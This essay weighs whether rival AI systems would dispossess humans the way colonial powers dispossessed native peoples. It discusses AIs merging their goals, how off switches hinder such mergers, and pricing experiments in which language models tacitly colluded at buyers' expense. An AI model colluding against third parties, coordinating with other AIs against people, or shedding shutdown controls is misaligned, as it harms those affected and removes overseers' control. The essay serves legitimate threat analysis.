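His paper is a good reason to doubt that AIs in general would set out to conquer. But colonial history suggests that people can lose their independence to others who have no such aim. Few settlers in Ohio wanted to rule over native nations. Most wanted farms, and settlers like them together took most of a continent. A settler who would never have robbed his neighbour could take native land with a clear conscience, because his own society's law gave little weight to the earlier owners' claims. His moral understanding was normal for his time, but his scruples did not fully extend to native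 people. Developers can at least test whether a model's scruples extend to everyone its work affects.

### AIs that partly side with people

Cannell, the commenter who disputed Ruthenis's account of colonisation, also objected that it was unlikely every AI would be misaligned. He argued that partly aligned AIs would each value people to some degree, so human welfare would be their Schelling point, a solution that separate parties settle on because it stands out. Truly misaligned AIs would be selfish and at odds with each other, and could form a counter-coalition only out of necessity. He compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and expected that the Axis powers would have fought each other if they had won.

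Ruthenis replied that many people do hope to control AIs that are all misaligned, but admitted that this was not the strongest version of the optimists' case. The exchange then turned to colonial history, and the stronger version went unanswered.

It deserves an answer, because most native peoples lacked a coalition like this. The Allies are a mixed precedent, though, because a coalition can be better than its enemies and still make a subject people wait for freedom. The Allies included the Soviet Union, and both Britain and France ruled large empires. In August 1941 Churchill and Roosevelt declared that they respected the right of all peoples to choose their government. A month later Churchill told Parliament that they had mainly meant the nations under Nazi rule. India became independent in 1947, after decades of campaigning and a war that left Britain too exhausted to hold it.

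How much the partly aligned AIs care also matters, because an AI with only a mild preference for people's welfare might accept compensation for letting them be harmed. Suppose that ten AIs could take everything people own and gain 10 each. Nine don't care about people, but the tenth would lose 30 from seeing them harmed, which leaves it 20 worse off. The other nine gain 90 between them, so they can give the tenth 25 to go along. If the tenth would lose 200 instead of 30, their 90 would not be enough.

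There is a more hopeful version in which no single AI has to be well aligned. If each AI's values are human values plus a random error, then a large number of AIs with equal bargaining power could reach a compromise in which the errors cancel. Whether they do depends on how similar the errors are. If each error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of r, the average of N of them has a variance of

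r + (1 − r)/N

If 100 AIs have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, the variance of their average error is 0.01. If the errors have a correlation of one half, the variance is still about 0.5, and adding a million more AIs barely changes it. AI companies borrow each other's methods, which can make their AIs' errors correlated, so people cannot count on having many AIs to keep them safe.

### Copies and model families

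A European king could not duplicate a loyal governor, but an AI company can run a million copies of one model. Alexander's hive-like factions come from Kokotajlo's guess about how companies will use this ability. Companies adapt a base model to different jobs by further training (fine-tuning) or written instructions (prompting). If they mostly use prompting, an AI's deepest values would come from the original training. Kokotajlo expects three to ten companies to be able to train the largest models, so there would be roughly as many factions as there were European powers competing for colonies.

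If companies instead fine-tune each AI deeply, the one that runs missile defence may have different values from the one that runs a factory. There would be more factions, each smaller, and people would have more room to bargain. Alexander asked whether it was worth trying to make AIs' values more diverse for this reason. Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but that too many other things would also have to go right.

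Copies of an AI system might not act together. In a 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo asked what would happen if companies ran billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann and the copies decided that they should be in charge. The person he was debating doubted that the copies would decide anything collectively, because cooperating is hard even with a near-copy of yourself, and thought most of them would probably end up working for the people who had created them or who worked with them every day.

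Whether copies of an AI with the same goal become rivals depends largely on the goal. Cortés and Narváez became enemies because both wanted to command Mexico, and two copies that each wanted to control the same data centre would be rivals in the same way. Two copies that both wanted the world to contain more paperclips would be allies, since neither would mind which of them made the paperclips.

Copying also gives people a source of information that native rulers never had. Menelik could not learn what the whole Italian army would do by questioning one prisoner, but if one copy of a model admits that it is misaligned, its developers can try to find where the training went wrong and recall all the other copies.

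### A common culture that includes people

Rival European powers shared a religion, though they fought over its details. They also had the same diplomatic customs and similar ideas of law, so they could make treaties that both sides understood. AIs from different companies have a shared background too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found them alike in their creative work, mistakes, weakness to the same attacks and choices in strategic games.

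AIs learn mostly from text that people wrote. They know human languages, laws and moral arguments, and people can read most of what AIs write. The gap in understanding that Ruthenis blames for the tribe's defeat should be much narrower between people and AIs, at least until AIs develop ways of communicating that people cannot follow.

Ethiopia's Christianity won it some sympathy in Russia. But a shared culture did not save the Cherokee. Many had become Christians, and the Cherokee adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper in English and Cherokee the next year. The United States removed them anyway because it wanted their land.

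### Could AIs merge their goals?

Fearon and Powell identified a problem in which rivals fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs could avoid this problem by making a kind of deal that states cannot.

Dai gave an example in the discussion under the post. Country A would win a war against country B nine times out of ten, and the war would cost each of them a trillion dollars. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B unless it came up ten. But if A lost the roll, it could still go to war. B's chance of losing everything would then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has no reason to agree to the roll.

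AIs might escape this trap by merging. Suppose that each AI has a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number according to how much the AI values it. Two AIs with utility functions U₁ and U₂ could together build a successor that maximises

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where the weight w reflects their relative strength. They then hand all their resources to the successor. Once they have done so, neither can go back on the deal, because neither still has an army of its own.

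Even in theory, it is hard to set the weights that a successor would give to each AI's goals. Suppose the two AIs own 100 units of resources, and each unit can make either one of the things the first AI wants or ten of the things the second wants. With equal weights, the successor would spend everything on the second AI's goal. The first AI's goal would need ten times the weight just to make the successor indifferent, and the successor would also need a rule for breaking ties. If a new invention then changed the ten-to-one ratio, one of the AIs would again get nothing. AIs whose goals had diminishing returns would have less trouble, and a good enough bargainer could plan for changes in the ratio.

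Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that AIs would have goals tidy enough to merge, because a neural network may behave as if it had a goal without storing that goal in any form that another AI could read or average. He also thought that AIs might find cooperation harder than people do. A program that can copy itself to any computer in the world could break an agreement and disappear, while people have bodies, which makes it difficult to hide from the police. AIs may also have stranger and more varied minds than people, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Another writer pointed out that a merging AI would have to be sure that its partner had not kept a hidden backup that could later betray the agreement.

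Dai replied that AIs would not have to write their goals down, because they could find the parts of their networks that encode those goals and train a successor on the combined output. Any AIs whose goals were easy to separate out could merge and would outcompete the rest. More generally, AI designers can explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did, and some of those minds will be far better at cooperating than people are. One participant answered that cooperation does not always win, since in nature genes that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it can spread. Dai said he meant cooperation with some way of ensuring it is mutual.

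Dai makes a good case that AIs could eventually merge, while Ngo gives good reasons why early ones could not, so it matters whether AIs can merge before people hand over control. Barnett, who hopes for a legal order that people and AIs share, expects the ability to coordinate to improve gradually. In his view people will hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are, so nobody will face a perfectly united group of AIs while people are still in charge. This is only partly reassuring, because conquest doesn't require perfect unity. Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the world beyond Europe with only oaths on a cross to bind them.

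Dai also argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it would seemingly be unable to merge with one that doesn't, since people could then shut down or change the merged AI. An off switch is therefore a barrier to mergers as well as a safeguard. But if merging makes AIs more competitive, AIs with off switches will fall behind, and developers will be tempted to remove the switches.

### What current models do with each other

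Researchers can already test whether AIs reach arrangements that harm a third party, and markets are a convenient place to do it. When sellers act together to keep prices high, buyers pay more and have no say in the arrangement.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had the cheapest models from four companies compete as sellers in a simulated market: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each seller paid 1.00 to make a unit and set a price every round for 200 rounds. It saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits. Lee told the models to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating, and they could not send messages.

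Sellers who compete fully would charge 1.33 in this market, and a cartel would charge 2.05. A seller who cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round and drives theirs down to 0.08. Lee measured collusion with the index

(average profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. A similar index for buyers is 1 under full competition and 0 under a cartel. Lee ran each of eleven mixes of models 20 times, and the table shows seven of them.

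| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

Models from rival companies could collude as effectively as copies of one model. The mix of Gemini and Claude came closest to a perfect cartel, and the seven mixed markets together were not significantly less collusive than the four single-model markets. The market with one seller from each company was an exception, with half its runs ending near the competitive level.

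The arrangements also held despite some cheating. Gemini opened at the highest price and tended to settle highest, while DeepSeek priced a few cents below it and collected more of the profit. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time.

The four GPT sellers came closest to parallel action in these experiments. They failed to coordinate, never settling on a price, and made less profit than competing sellers would have. But their prices drifted so high that buyers were worse off than under a cartel.

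Keppo and colleagues ran similar markets with versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers. Two sellers instructed to pursue long-run profit raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The rise was 10 percent when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and 7 percent when one had less market data than the other. Three sellers pursuing long-run profit raised prices 36 percent, but four raised them only 11 percent and five 3 percent. A larger model paired with a smaller one colluded about as well as two equals, with the larger model leading. Collusion therefore weakened when sellers differed in patience or information, or when there were more than three of them, but differences in ability had little effect.

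*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, studied AI sellers that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's summary, pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Lee also describes an earlier experiment in which two AI sellers, without communicating, partitioned a market with two products, each withdrawing from the one the other could make more cheaply.

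These results do not establish that AIs prefer their own kind. Kundu and colleagues came closer to testing this with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, for example, both players might get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When the researchers gave nine models an ordinary dilemma of this kind, all the recent ones defected nearly every time.

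The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time when similarity was 80 percent, then less and less as it rose further. The older GPT-4o chose roughly at random.

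The models' written reasoning suggests calculation more than loyalty, and it rarely included concern for the other player's welfare. If an AI expects the other player to match its choice with probability b and otherwise defect, then under the payoffs above cooperating is worth 3b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one third. Some models assumed instead that a player who did not match them would do the opposite. Defecting is then worth b + 5(1 − b), and cooperating is better only when b is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker its own choice could not affect, so it defected even against a player it believed to be identical.

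This kind of reasoning could favour AIs over people, because an AI will usually be more like another AI than like a person. When the models read each other's reasoning, they consistently judged themselves to be very similar. But Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were only random noise, so anyone who can fake a score, including a person, can exploit them. Cooperation became much harder in games with more than two players. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study, found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where every player benefits from a shared fund whether or not it has contributed. A conspiracy of many AIs would face the same temptation to free-ride.

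Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples of each decision and used no human players. Lee used one set of instructions and set the models' reasoning to the minimum. Most of the models in these studies were small and cheap, and all of them pursued goals set by researchers, for points in a game. The pricing experiments show that AIs can reach an outcome that hurts a third party without any agreement or intent to harm. They are much weaker evidence about whether AIs with large goals of their own would risk a takeover together.

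### What a single analogy can establish

One historical analogy used by people who are optimistic about AI is the end of Europe's wars of religion, after which people with incompatible beliefs gradually learned to live under the same laws. But in that history, as in colonial history, a weaker group lost protections it had been promised. In 1598 the French king granted the Huguenots, the country's Protestant minority, freedom of worship in many places and the right to hold fortified towns. A later king took the fortresses away in 1629, and his successor banned their religion in 1685. Which analogy fits AI better depends on whether people will be more like the parties to the peace or more like those outside it, and we cannot learn that from history.

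A single case, such as the Ohio country, can still refute the claim that rivals always protect the people caught between them, however much AIs differ from empires. Estimating how likely something is takes more. Suppose that rival empires dispossessed weaker peoples nine times in ten, and that there is a 30 percent chance that AIs will resemble those empires in the ways that mattered. The chance that people lose control to rival AIs is then

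0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × q

where q is the chance that they lose control if AIs don't resemble empires. Depending on q, the answer can be anything from 27 to 97 percent. Colonial history gives us neither q nor the 30 percent. Even the nine in ten is shakier than it looks, because the cases were not independent. A handful of states with similar ships, weapons and beliefs carried out most of the conquests, so a hundred dispossessions are not like a hundred separate trials.

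The colonial cases help identify which facts about AIs matter. Developers can test whether models try to get what people have and whether any would protect people even to its own disadvantage, and governments can track how much longer people could shut AIs down.
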